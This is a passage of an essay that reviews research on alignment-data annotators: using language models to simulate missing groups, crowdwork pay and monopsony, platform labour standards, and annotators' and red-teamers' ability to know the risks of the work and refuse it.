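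Shirali and colleagues would maximise the average reward instead, which lets a few people who care a lot outweigh many who hardly care. In their example, three types of user are equally common: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is highest for long and short summaries, but a standard training method favours medium ones because it is based on how often people prefer each length, not how strongly.

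Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. So developers could learn more from their existing annotators by keeping each person's labels linked, though this also makes annotators easier to identify.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

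A developer could avoid recruitment by telling a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people and four models from 2023, covering 16 American identities. They checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members answering for themselves or to those of outsiders imitating the group.

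For several groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what group members said themselves. When participants described life in America, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for blind and other visually impaired people, and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When one model was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer opened by expressing regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances" of the border. Wang and colleagues call this *misportrayal*. They trace it to training text, which rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns about "a blind person" largely from passages that contain that phrase.

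They also found that a model's answers vary less than a real group's, a problem called *flattening*. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which discourages unusual answers. Across 100 responses to a question, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Making its output more random didn't solve this, because the model started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

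Wang and colleagues did not find misportrayal when the task was to label a message as toxic or reword it positively, since identity made little difference to those answers. This result is the most relevant to alignment data and suggests that models might be better at rating text than at describing a person's life.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested rating directly and also found problems. They gave 23 open models demographic profiles and measured whether the models' ratings moved closer to those of real annotators who fitted each profile. For models with the usual chatbot training, profiles for White people and men improved the match slightly, while profiles for Black people, Asian people and women made it worse. The match worsened most for ratings of offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by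 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have learned that certain people take offence, but not which comments offend them. Larger models were no better at using the profiles.

Newer commercial models still have this problem. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, told GPT-5.2 to rate offensiveness as people of different ages. It missed the average rating of people over 50 by 28 percentage points, about the same as when it had no profile. Combining the model's ratings with 200 human labels reduced the error to about 5 points. How the researchers distributed those labels mattered much less. They had designed a system to send more of them to groups that the model predicted badly, but choosing annotators at random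 worked nearly as well for the over-50s and better on average.

Survey researchers have reached similar conclusions about simulated respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and concluded that the method should "be used only with great caution". *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a simulated sample reproduces the overall answers but not the people who gave them.

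### Where a model does better than a person

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for using models in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked a model what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of having it play one member of the group. They tested this on 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group it targeted. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Models also guessed the group's overall view more accurately than people did, including members of the group.

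One woman's yes or no is a poor estimate of the percentage of women who would say yes, even if she answers honestly. But an average of three to five people is also a low bar for a model. If a group is evenly split, an average of five people typically misses by about 22 percentage points, and an average of 97 misses by about 5. A developer that would otherwise hire one annotator per comment might do better with a model, but one that can afford 97 would not.

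The models' advantage also shrinks for the groups developers most need to hear from. The models' errors grew as Amin and colleagues made the groups more specific, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People significantly outperformed most models at identifying which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. The study had no data on displaced women who speak rare languages, a group that is both specific and uncommon.

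Developers can test a model before relying on its labels in place of a person's. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) take at least three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With each model's best prompt, 95 of the 201 combinations they tested passed.

A model can pass the test while disagreeing with a minority, because the test usually compares it with annotators drawn from the whole pool. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group. About 100 items are often enough, which means around 300 labels from the group, or ten hours' work at two minutes a label. So a developer that wants to replace a group's members with a model still needs some of them to test whether it can.

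### Whether the people replaced keep a say

Simulation solves part of the consent problem. If a model reads the hateful posts, the woman in the camp doesn't have to. Wang and colleagues accept that sparing people distressing material can be a good reason to use models. The case for simulation is strongest when the work only extends the designers' own judgment, because that work never depended on who she was.

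Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, took replacement further by inventing 5,000 "villagers" with ages, incomes and personalities modelled on American statistics. The villagers supplied 50,000 preferences for training a chatbot, and the researchers present the dataset as free of privacy concerns. They found that training benefited the more educated villagers most. Invented villagers can't be coerced or underpaid, but they also can't correct the researchers. Models from the same family supplied the preferences, learned from them and judged the results. Berber and Oğuztüzün say the preferences should be checked against those of real people.

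Where annotators hold authority, predicting their answers accurately isn't enough, just as a perfect forecast of how a town will vote doesn't give the town a vote. Amin and colleagues concede that some decisions need the affected people to take part, even if a model estimates their views better. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, warns that people can lose influence even when they remain in the process. If a model writes the labels and annotators only check them, its suggestions can anchor their judgment.

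Simulation can also override a refusal. If the woman turns the job down because she distrusts the system's users, the vendor could prompt a model to answer as a displaced woman who speaks her language, using whatever her neighbours have posted online. Her refusal would then no longer keep an imitation of her judgment out of the system.

The threat of replacement can lower her pay even if she accepts. In the earlier example, an even split of the gains gave her $16 an hour because the vendor would pay up to $30. If the vendor could get work it considered good enough from a model for the equivalent of $4 an hour, the same split would give her $3. Her position would be stronger if the developer had to test the model within her group first, because the test can't happen unless some of the group's members agree to supply the labels.

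## Measurements of pay and bargaining power in crowdwork

A cheap substitute would weaken the woman's position, but a vendor that can't replace her may still be able to pay her much less than her work is worth. That depends on how easily she and the other speakers could go elsewhere, which economists have measured for some kinds of online work, most thoroughly for the small tasks on Mechanical Turk.

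### Power over wages

Economists call an employer's power to set wages *monopsony*. The word originally suggested a single buyer, but *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) applies it to any employer that could cut wages without losing its whole workforce. In a perfectly competitive market, a vendor that paid slightly less than the going rate would lose all its workers to rivals. Real workers often stay because they have few other employers to choose from, don't know about better offers, or like the job for reasons other than money.

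The usual measure of bargaining power is the elasticity of labour supply to one employer, *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when that employer alone raises its pay by 1%. If *e* is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers. The lower the elasticity, the more freely the employer can cut pay. Across 73 studies of ordinary and online jobs, Caldwell and colleagues found a median elasticity of 1.9.

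They also describe an experiment in which Uber drivers could earn 10–50% more per trip for one week. Drivers who could also work for Lyft, a rival, responded significantly more strongly to Uber's pay. By the same logic, a second vendor recruiting in the camp would strengthen the woman's position even if she never worked for it.

### Experiments on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk looks competitive because it has thousands of employers, known as requesters, and workers can switch between them in seconds. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it is by reanalysing five experiments, run by other researchers or by members of the same team, that had varied pay at random.

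Three of the experiments used hidden offers. The researchers first posted a simple task and asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future jobs. They randomly divided those who said yes into groups, then posted the same new job at different rates, each visible to only one group. Workers came across the job through normal browsing and didn't know other people saw a different rate.

In one of these experiments, 1,800 workers were offered 3, 4 or 5 cents to sort a product review as positive or negative. Of the 600 people in each group, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Paying two-thirds more attracted only 4% more workers. Another experiment asked people to think of uses for a brick, and 69% accepted for 25 cents, 58% for 5 cents and 52% for no pay.

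The other two experiments offered extra work at random pay rates to people who had just finished a similar task. These gave elasticities of 0.23 and 0.05. The average over all five experiments, weighted by precision, was 0.14, and the hidden offers alone gave 0.06. Dube and colleagues also tracked more than 600,000 batches of real tasks between 2014 and 2017 to see how much faster the better-paid ones filled. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, they estimated an elasticity of 0.08.

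An elasticity of about 0.1 is therefore a fair summary. Two of the three hidden-offer experiments were too imprecise to rule out zero, but every estimate is far below 1.9. In an interview for Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (2018), Suresh Naidu, one of the researchers, said that in a competitive market a 10% raise might double or triple the number of takers. He attributed the weak response on the platform to its crude search tools, workers' differing tastes, and the concentration of demand, since about a tenth of requesters post 98–99% of the tasks. Workers also had no real way to negotiate.

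### From an elasticity to a wage

Suppose a task is worth *p* to the requester, and the number of workers who accept it at wage *w* is proportional to *w*^*e*, where *e* is the elasticity of labor supply. The requester's profit is then proportional to (*p* − *w*) × *w*^*e*, which is highest when *w*/*p* = *e*/(1 + *e*). This fraction is the workers' share of the value they produce. It is about 9% at an elasticity of 0.1 and about 66% at the median of 1.9.

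Dube and colleagues put the share on Mechanical Turk at "less than 20%". This bound is looser than the 9% figure partly because their 2018 formula adds two elasticities, one for attracting workers to a batch of tasks and one for keeping them there.

If the woman's work is worth $30 an hour to the vendor, the formula gives a wage of $2.73 at an elasticity of 0.1 and $19.66 at 1.9. The vendor's $6 offer would maximise its profit if the elasticity in the camp were 0.25.

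The 9% is a calculation, and nobody observed what the tasks were worth to the requesters. It assumes that a requester knows the elasticity, posts one take-it-or-leave-it price, has no other way to attract workers and uses all its monopsony power. Caldwell and colleagues stress that an employer may not fully use this power. A minimum wage may stop the employer from cutting pay, or the employer may pay more because better-paid workers try harder. A developer that wants thoughtful judgments instead of random clicks has good reason to pay more.

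Actual pay could also be lower than the formula implies. *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) explains that the simple version of the formula fits requesters who need the work quickly. A patient requester loses little when someone refuses, because the offer stays up until somebody else accepts it, so the requester's most profitable wage is lower. A vendor with several months to fill its quota in the camp would be a patient requester.

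A low elasticity doesn't show that workers are desperate. Many of the people who thought up uses for a brick would have done it for nothing, so money made little difference to them. Money might also make little difference in the camp. If any wage above $2 beats the kitchen, nearly everyone might accept $3, and an offer of $20 would attract few more. The elasticity would be close to zero in both cases, although only the people in the camp are in a poor position to refuse.

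Targeted recruitment can increase an employer's power by letting it pay different people different rates. Caldwell and colleagues note that an employer able to do this with two groups makes the most profit by keeping a larger share of the value produced by the group whose willingness to work depends less on pay. At the time of the experiments, requesters on Mechanical Turk could select workers by little besides location and past approval rate. A vendor that recruits displaced speakers of one language has already separated them from its other annotators, so it could easily pay them a different rate.

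### Earnings after unpaid time

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses records from a browser extension that logged when 2,676 workers accepted and submitted each of 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted many more tasks, which pulled down workers' earnings. Workers also spent unpaid time searching for tasks, doing work that requesters rejected, and starting tasks they didn't finish. About 13% of the logged tasks earned nothing, mostly because the worker never submitted them.

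The $2 median describes a typical user better than a typical hour of work, because it gives someone who tried the site for an afternoon as much weight as someone who used it for a year. Half of the workers logged about six hours or less in total. Inexperience can't fully explain the low pay, because half of the workers who earned more than the minimum wage had completed 12 tasks or fewer. The sample may also be unusual because workers chose to install the extension.

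For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) tracked 100 Mechanical Turk workers over 40,903 tasks and found that a third of their daily working time went on unpaid work such as looking for tasks and messaging requesters. Counting that time reduced their median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. An advertised rate can therefore overstate what a worker earns. If the vendor pays the woman $6 an hour only while a post is on her screen, and she spends a third of her day waiting for posts to load, she earns $4 an hour.

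These studies mostly describe simple tasks from before the chatbot boom, and today's annotators may write long critiques for much better pay. It is hard to find out how many do, because most of the NeurIPS papers that Hawkins and Mittelstadt examined didn't report pay, and commercial vendors have even less reason to publish their rates.

### Minimum standards on today's platforms

Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, provides the most recent broad check of online work platforms and scores each one out of ten. Its staff read a platform's terms, question its managers and survey its workers, and award a point only where they find clear evidence that the platform meets a standard.

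| Platform | Main kind of work | Score | Evidence that most workers earn the local minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Translation | 8 | Yes |
| Elharefa | Freelance jobs, Middle East and North Africa | 8 | Yes |
| Prolific | Research participation and AI data | 5 | No |
| Appen | AI data | 3 | Point not awarded |
| Remotasks | AI data | 2 | No |
| Upwork | Freelance jobs | 1 | No |
| Clickworker | Small tasks | 1 | No |
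| Amazon Mechanical Turk | Small tasks | 0 | No |

Only four of the 16 platforms earned the point for a local minimum wage, and none of those four mainly supplies AI data. Appen, a large data vendor, showed that it had a minimum wage policy but did not earn the point, because a platform must first show that it pays workers on time for everything they complete. No platform earned the point for collective bargaining.

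A low Fairwork score may mean that a platform treats workers badly or only that its managers didn't answer Fairwork's questions. High scores are also limited evidence of how workers are treated, because platforms earn some of their points for written promises. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, went from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service, and Fairwork says that someone now needs to check whether those changes help workers in practice.

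Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Of these, 31% had done work they were never paid for, and 38% had been paid late. Only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time, though 58% relied on this kind of work as their main income. Fairwork didn't try to recruit a representative sample, and the figures cover translators and designers as well as annotators. Someone who depends on a platform for their main income is in a weak position to dispute a missing payment.

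In *Platform work international governance from the bottom-up*, Valente asked 448 online workers which rights they most wanted. A third chose the local minimum wage, and another 18% chose payment for all completed work. This survey and Fairwork's both covered 16 platforms over almost the same period, so their samples probably overlap and the two results aren't independent. Still, few workers would ask for a minimum wage if they already earned comfortably more.

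Some platforms have improved conditions for annotators. Remotasks now pays workers for the time they spend loading and reviewing a task before they start it. It also limits how many tasks one person can claim, which leaves more for others.

### Whether scarce skills raise pay

Freelancers with distinctive skills seem to do much better than people sorting product reviews. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) studied a large platform where workers bid for longer jobs by naming an hourly rate. In a typical month, about 16,600 people applied and only 1,100 got work, so one might expect competition to have pushed rates down to the lowest anyone would accept.

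It didn't. Stanton and Thomas estimate that each hour of work created $4.24 of gains, meaning value beyond what both sides would have had without the deal. Workers got $1.97 of this, or 46%. That is close to an even split, whereas the vendor's offer of $6 gives the woman in the camp only 14% of the gains. (This isn't comparable with the 9% on Mechanical Turk, which is a share of everything the work is worth.)

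Workers kept so much partly because buyers didn't see them as interchangeable. A typical difference in applicants' skills and records affected demand as much as a 38% difference in price. Buyers also considered only 18 applicants on average, so similar workers rarely competed directly.

The main data are from 2008 to 2010, but a 2023 survey of 113 workers found that they still set rates roughly 23–38% above their costs. The estimate covers only people who got hired. Deducting five minutes for every application, successful or not, cuts the workers' total gains by more than half.

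Bids on the freelancing platform are the best evidence that scarcity can give workers bargaining power, but they also show why local wages still matter. A freelancer's costs include whatever they could have earned elsewhere. Bids moved with exchange rates because a stronger dollar makes online work more attractive than a job at home. Hired workers charged an average of 28% more than their costs. At that markup, a worker who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere would ask for $25.60, while one whose only alternative is a kitchen job at $2 an hour would ask for $2.56.

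A rare language might justify a much larger markup than 28%, but to get it, a speaker has to know that the language is scarce and be able to set a price. In the camp, the vendor sets the price and can replace a speaker with her neighbour. Scarcity would help the refugees only if they could agree as a group to hold out for higher pay.

Pay for alignment data also seems to depend on location and credentials, since Meta's rates for Community Alignment varied with annotators' country and education. If pay depended only on how useful a comparison was to the developer, country would affect it only where answers from some countries were more useful. Few published figures compare annotators' pay by language, so some speakers of rare languages may be paid very well.

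Competition between vendors should help annotators, but less so when the vendors are bidding for the same developer's contract, because they then compete on price as well as for annotators. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, linked Amazon to 18 suppliers of human data work, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. A speaker who can choose between three vendors may find that all three are working to the same developer's budget.

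Economists also disagree about what would happen if a regulator made vendors pay more. In the monopsony model, a modest minimum wage can raise pay without destroying jobs, because the employer was paying less than the work was worth. Stanton and Thomas simulated a 10% tax on buyers of freelance work and found that workers lost out, even when they received the tax revenue, because buyers posted fewer jobs. They also cite an experiment in which buyers affected by a $3 wage floor posted fewer jobs. The effect on the woman in the camp depends largely on whether the developer would rather pay $16 or drop her language.

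### Whether generous pay misleads people

Ethics boards that limit payments worry that the money will stop people from thinking about the risks. *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (Halpern et al., 2021) reports two randomised trials that tested this with nearly 1,300 American patients. The researchers offered real payments of $0, $200 or $500 for joining a medical study on giving up smoking, and $0, $100 or $300 for joining one on walking more.

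Payment increased enrolment in the smoking study, from 22% with no payment to 36% at $200 and 47% at $500. It made no significant difference in the walking study, where 45%, 48% and 43% enrolled.

A rise in enrolment alone doesn't show undue inducement, so Halpern and colleagues checked whether payment weakened the link between how risky a person thought the study was and whether they joined. If $500 had impaired people's judgment, those who saw serious risks should have enrolled almost as readily as those who didn't. They found no evidence of this in either trial, and no evidence that the money influenced poorer patients more.

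For *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017), the economist Sandro Ambuehl offered people either a small or a much larger sum to eat whole insects. Before deciding, they could choose between a video arguing for eating insects and one arguing against it. People offered the larger sum were more likely to pick the favourable video. The money seems to have changed what they chose to learn, and so what they expected the experience to be like.

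That isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who stands to earn a lot loses more by wrongly refusing, so reasons to accept become more useful to them. But it means a consent form can work less well when the pay is high, even if everything in it is true. For example, an annotator with a generous offer might read the page about counselling closely and skim the page about nightmares.

Neither experiment applies neatly to annotation. Halpern's patients considered a single payment for a low-risk study, and they could refuse without losing their livelihood. The woman in the camp would depend on her pay every week, and the harm from reading hateful posts may build up slowly after she comes to need the money. The finding about poorer patients is reassuring, but even a poor American patient has alternatives that she lacks. Ambuehl's result may apply better because annotators also decide how much to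 find out about unpleasant work, although distress at a threat lasts longer than disgust at an insect.

A vendor could easily run the missing experiment by asking annotators how harmful they expect a batch of hateful posts to be, offering them different rates at random, and checking whether high pay makes the worried ones accept as readily as the rest. The Mechanical Turk experiments are a weak substitute. Large percentage raises attracted few extra workers, which gives little reason to think that money overwhelms people's judgment, but the sums were tiny and the tasks harmless.

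There is much stronger evidence that pay is too low than that it is too tempting. Logged earnings, workers' reports of missing payments and measured elasticities all point to low pay or weak bargaining power. The most precise figures come from small tasks in the 2010s, however, and well-paid specialists are an exception. The evidence that high pay distorts judgment comes from a laboratory, and the trials with real patients found no such distortion. The vendor therefore has more reason to raise the woman's pay above $6 than to worry that $16 would distort her judgment. If it is still concerned, it can have her read a sample of the posts before it tells her the rate.

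## Interviews and surveys on what annotators can know and refuse

A sample of the posts would show the woman in the camp what the work looks like. She would still have to trust the vendor about what the ratings are for, what happens if she skips a batch, and whether she can stop for a month and come back. The main evidence on what real annotators can know and refuse comes from interviews and surveys. Most of these studies are small, and all rely on people who agreed to talk, so they are better evidence of how consent can fail than of how often it fails.

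### Knowing the task and its purpose

Annotators on crowdwork platforms learn about a task mainly from its description, so whoever writes the description decides how much they know when they accept it. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 of these task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities. All but one were in the United States, and most had posted tasks involving hate speech or stereotypes on Prolific or Mechanical Turk. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, publications and referrals, and designers who volunteer to discuss how they warn people probably take more care than most.

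Some of them deliberately kept descriptions vague because people who know what a study is about may answer differently. One preferred to say that a task collected opinions about a computer system, without saying up front that it asked for concerns about a sensitive subject. The worry is reasonable, since annotators who hear that a vendor is looking for hatred of refugees may find more of it. But the vendor can hide what it expects to find without hiding the subject. It could tell the woman that some of the posts threaten refugees, which is what she needs to know, without saying which posts it considers threats.

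It is harder for annotators to find out what their work is for. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the labour union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, 36% believed it would replace their own, and 54% were concerned about AI and surveillance. These are beliefs about how companies will use the work, and a union's survey may reach unhappy workers more easily than contented ones. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, so it is doubtful that they understood those tasks when they accepted them.

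### Knowing the risks

The designers Qian and colleagues interviewed mostly guessed how much their annotators could bear. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen the worst of the internet. Another worked out with colleagues how harmful each piece of content could be. A third added a warning only if enough of the material was negative.

They also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Some thought an honest task description was enough, or relied on keywords such as "toxicity". Others wrote that the material might be sensitive or controversial, wording broad enough to also cover a debate about taxes. A few explicitly mentioned hate speech or warned that the task might cause fear and depression.

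Hardly anyone checked the designers' choices. One designer's company reviewed every part of a task before posting it, but another designer said a colleague who failed to inform workers would face no consequences. All the academic designers said their ethics boards had classed their research as exempt from the stricter rules on human subjects.

Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without any guidance or chance to consent. Four Stanford students heard about the case from members of Turkopticon, a worker-run group that supports people on Mechanical Turk. The account is second-hand and covers one case, but some task designers had heard similar complaints directly. One told Qian and colleagues about a worker who said a task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).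 Another remembered emails from people who had felt unprepared and wanted a warning next time.

Even people with secure jobs can misjudge the work. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed, and interviewed 22. Participants were recruited through personal contacts, technology companies and vendors, and 78% of those surveyed were full-time employees, so the sample probably leaves out the people with the least bargaining power. One participant had expected "a really easy job", but it wasn't. Several wanted better warnings about the tasks, the content and the possible effects. One suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them other assignments.

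Even if annotators are warned before their first shift, they can't know how they will feel after three months. The woman in the camp might reasonably agree to annotate hateful posts for a week and later find that she can't stop thinking about them. Her consent would then depend less on the original form than on whether she could change her mind.

Targeted recruitment makes warnings harder to get right. Prolific lets people say in advance that they will accept sensitive tasks, and lets designers invite only those people. One designer switched this filter off because the study needed people who would be sensitive to the material. Another avoided screening to keep marginalised people in the sample. Filtering can skew the sample, but a designer who drops the filter can still put a plain warning at the start of the task, so that people who haven't agreed in advance can decide whether to take part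 before seeing any of the material.

### Declining one task

Some annotators know what a task involves and still don't feel able to refuse it. The Stanford students heard that annotation is the main income for some workers, and that a disturbing task may be the best-paid one available to them. By the standard account of coercion, nobody has coerced these workers, but they earn less that day if they turn the task down.

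One of the students, Zach Robertson, later earned $100 an hour as an annotator, writing difficult reasoning questions to test OpenAI's model. He contrasted this with reports of contractors earning $1 or $2 an hour, and concluded that the most graphic work tends to pay badly while expert work pays well. A disturbing task can therefore pay poorly by the industry's standards and still be the best offer a particular worker has.

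Workers who decline an upsetting task may also lose pay while they wait for another. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they earned anything when no tasks were available. Few respondents could easily afford to lose pay. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

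Refusing also costs workers more once they have begun a task. Qian and colleagues interviewed one designer who let people withdraw without penalty before they started. Another told workers they could leave at any time without negative effects, but those who left early lost their pay. Under that rule, someone who meets a distressing post 25 minutes into a half-hour task has to finish it or lose everything she has earned. Paying for the minutes already worked would make it much easier to leave.

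Designers may never learn why people left a task early. One platform gave a feedback form only to those who finished, so the people a task upset most were the least likely to be heard. One designer addressed this with a form that appeared when someone tried to leave. Another had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their difficulties whenever they had the chance to complain.

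### Stopping without losing future work

A worker can be free to leave a task and still face consequences later. Qian and colleagues explain that crowdwork platforms rate workers and that these ratings can determine which jobs workers see and how often. Mechanical Turk has no equivalent system for workers to rate the people who hire them, so workers share warnings about bad requesters on outside sites such as Turkopticon and Reddit. Silva (2026) adds in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that crowdworkers typically get paid for a task only if the client approves the result.

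Suppose the woman in the camp works 30 hours a week at $6 an hour. If she skips a two-hour batch and nothing else happens, she loses $12. If skipping it lowers her rating and she sees a quarter fewer tasks for the next four weeks, she loses another $180. If the vendor suspends her account, she loses all her work on that platform, including tasks she was happy to do. Even if she has never seen anyone penalized for skipping a batch, she may decide that finishing it is safer if the vendor won't say how it calculates ratings.

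Complaining can carry a similar risk. Silva cites media reports from 2025 that GlobalLogic, a vendor, fired workers who were improving Google's Gemini models and had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Other workers may conclude that the complaints caused the dismissals, though the order of events doesn't prove it. Silva also cites a 2024 investigation by Intercept Brasil, which found that one platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action.

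Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, told Silva's organisation that its contributors "choose when and how much they work". Nobody makes them log in, and many probably value that freedom, but it is worth less to someone who needs the income and can't tell whether tasks will still be available when she returns.

Confidentiality agreements make it harder both to know what the work involves and to refuse it. An annotator who has signed one may be afraid to ask a friend, a doctor or a union whether her experience is normal. New recruits know less because former workers kept quiet. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say workers need to be able to organise without fear of breaking these agreements. The agreements also make research harder. To protect survey participants' anonymity, Zhang and colleagues didn't ask them to name their employers and told them not to.

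Clients have reasons to want secrecy, since an annotator may see an unreleased product or a flaw that others could exploit. But a company can protect those secrets and still let workers discuss their pay, hours and health. Amazon says in its promotional materials that it checks whether staff at data-labelling vendors on its cloud marketplace sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon checks their working conditions.

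### Workers' own accounts

The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to avoid some of these obstacles by having data workers do the research. Its main collection contains work by 19 people in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany, who studied their own workplaces with their colleagues. They chose the questions and the format, such as an essay, a comic or a film. Colleagues may tell them things they would hide from a visiting academic. But people who join such a project have probably seen something they want to change, so their accounts can't show what is typical.

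In *Data Workers Organizing*, one of the films, Mathenge and three former colleagues describe their work at Sama, a data vendor in Nairobi. Mathenge spent two years there as an annotator and team leader, and he says the conditions led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. His demands include a living wage, clear rules on pay and a role for unions. He also wants companies to recruit more openly and include people from more diverse backgrounds, so he evidently doesn't think wider recruitment requires worse terms.

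Kenya's Data Labelers Association makes overlapping demands for better pay and mental health care, and for an end to confidentiality agreements that *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) calls "draconian". In the same piece, the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, describes spending eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers on behalf of an AI chatbot, changing his gender and persona as an algorithm instructed. After some months he had insomnia and PTSD, and the work had damaged his marriage.

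Asia was able to stop, but only after his health failed. His account is one man's testimony, and he now leads a campaign on the subject. Neither of his jobs clearly produced alignment data, so his account is poor evidence about what happens to people who rank chatbot answers. It is better evidence about the labour market where vendors find annotators, in which someone who declines one unpleasant job may find the next no better.

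### When the worker has to imagine the harm

Red-teamers have to think of harmful material themselves, which is a different problem from only reading it. The Stanford students suggested that red-teaming might give workers more control than content moderation. Zhang and colleagues found that this control can itself cause distress. One participant had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how the writers used language, and share the findings with the team. The better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this *moral injury*, or distress at having acted against one's own values.

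Only nine people in the survey and seven in the interviews did any red-teaming, and most of them had other duties. Survey participants overall rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" on average, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep tended to be worse among people who spent more hours a week with the content (a correlation of 0.36) or more hours at a stretch (0.43). Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, while most of the sample spent 30 to 40. The study therefore can't show whether an hour of red-teaming does more harm than an hour of moderation.

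*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues from other professions that active participation brings particular risks. For example, some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas. The paper also cites a virtual reality experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. They knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, though less when she communicated only by text. That weaker result is probably more relevant to red-teamers, most of whom work through text. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and they acknowledge that red-teamers in Anthropic's early project felt positive about their tasks. Those workers could choose their own topics, which may have helped.

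Pendse and colleagues suggest several ways to protect red-teamers:

- using a separate username or computer profile for the work, so that it is easier to leave the role behind
- time to talk with other red-teamers about how the work felt
- a mixture of projects, with limits on exposure to the worst material
- regular news of the safety features that resulted from their work

These ideas are plausible and mostly cheap, but the evidence behind them comes from other jobs. In one study of content moderators, those who talked to colleagues about the work were less distressed, and so were those with access to mental health services, though using the services made no significant difference. Some moderators feared that counsellors would report to their employer. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it.

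In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that presents no new data, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn against treating unused support as proof that nobody needs it. They also say that a company's own employees, though better paid and more secure in their jobs than contractors, may not be able to turn down a request to red-team.

One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list of prompts helped because they hadn't come up with the words themselves. This could help with targeted recruitment, since *STAR* found no clear advantage in having members of a group write the attacks on that group. A vendor could have someone else write them and ask the woman only to judge the model's answers, though she would still have to read abuse of refugees.

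### Disclosing an identity as part of the job

A vendor that recruits people for their background has to ask about it, and may also ask them to explain how it affects their judgments. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested what this is like for 30 people on Prolific, paying them £9 an hour. Seventeen described themselves as White and ten as Black.

Participants first named their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, linked each passage to part of their identity and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average. The researchers invited everyone to a follow-up interview, and five accepted.

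Some people found this painful. One man of mixed White and Black Caribbean background said remembering his childhood could be "a little bit emotional". A White woman felt guilty about the advantages her colour had given her. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she learned that Prolific wouldn't pass on her data. Participants also disclosed things the job didn't strictly require. One woman, responding to a line in the beauty advertisement, wrote that she was unhappy with her skin.

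Other participants wrote very little. One man's entire explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as *strategic withdrawal*, in which people held back because the task was too personal or too much effort for the pay. This is hard to confirm, since a bored or hurried worker might write the same thing. But if they are right, a short answer can be a way to refuse without saying so, and a vendor that grades explanations by length or detail would penalize people for protecting their privacy.

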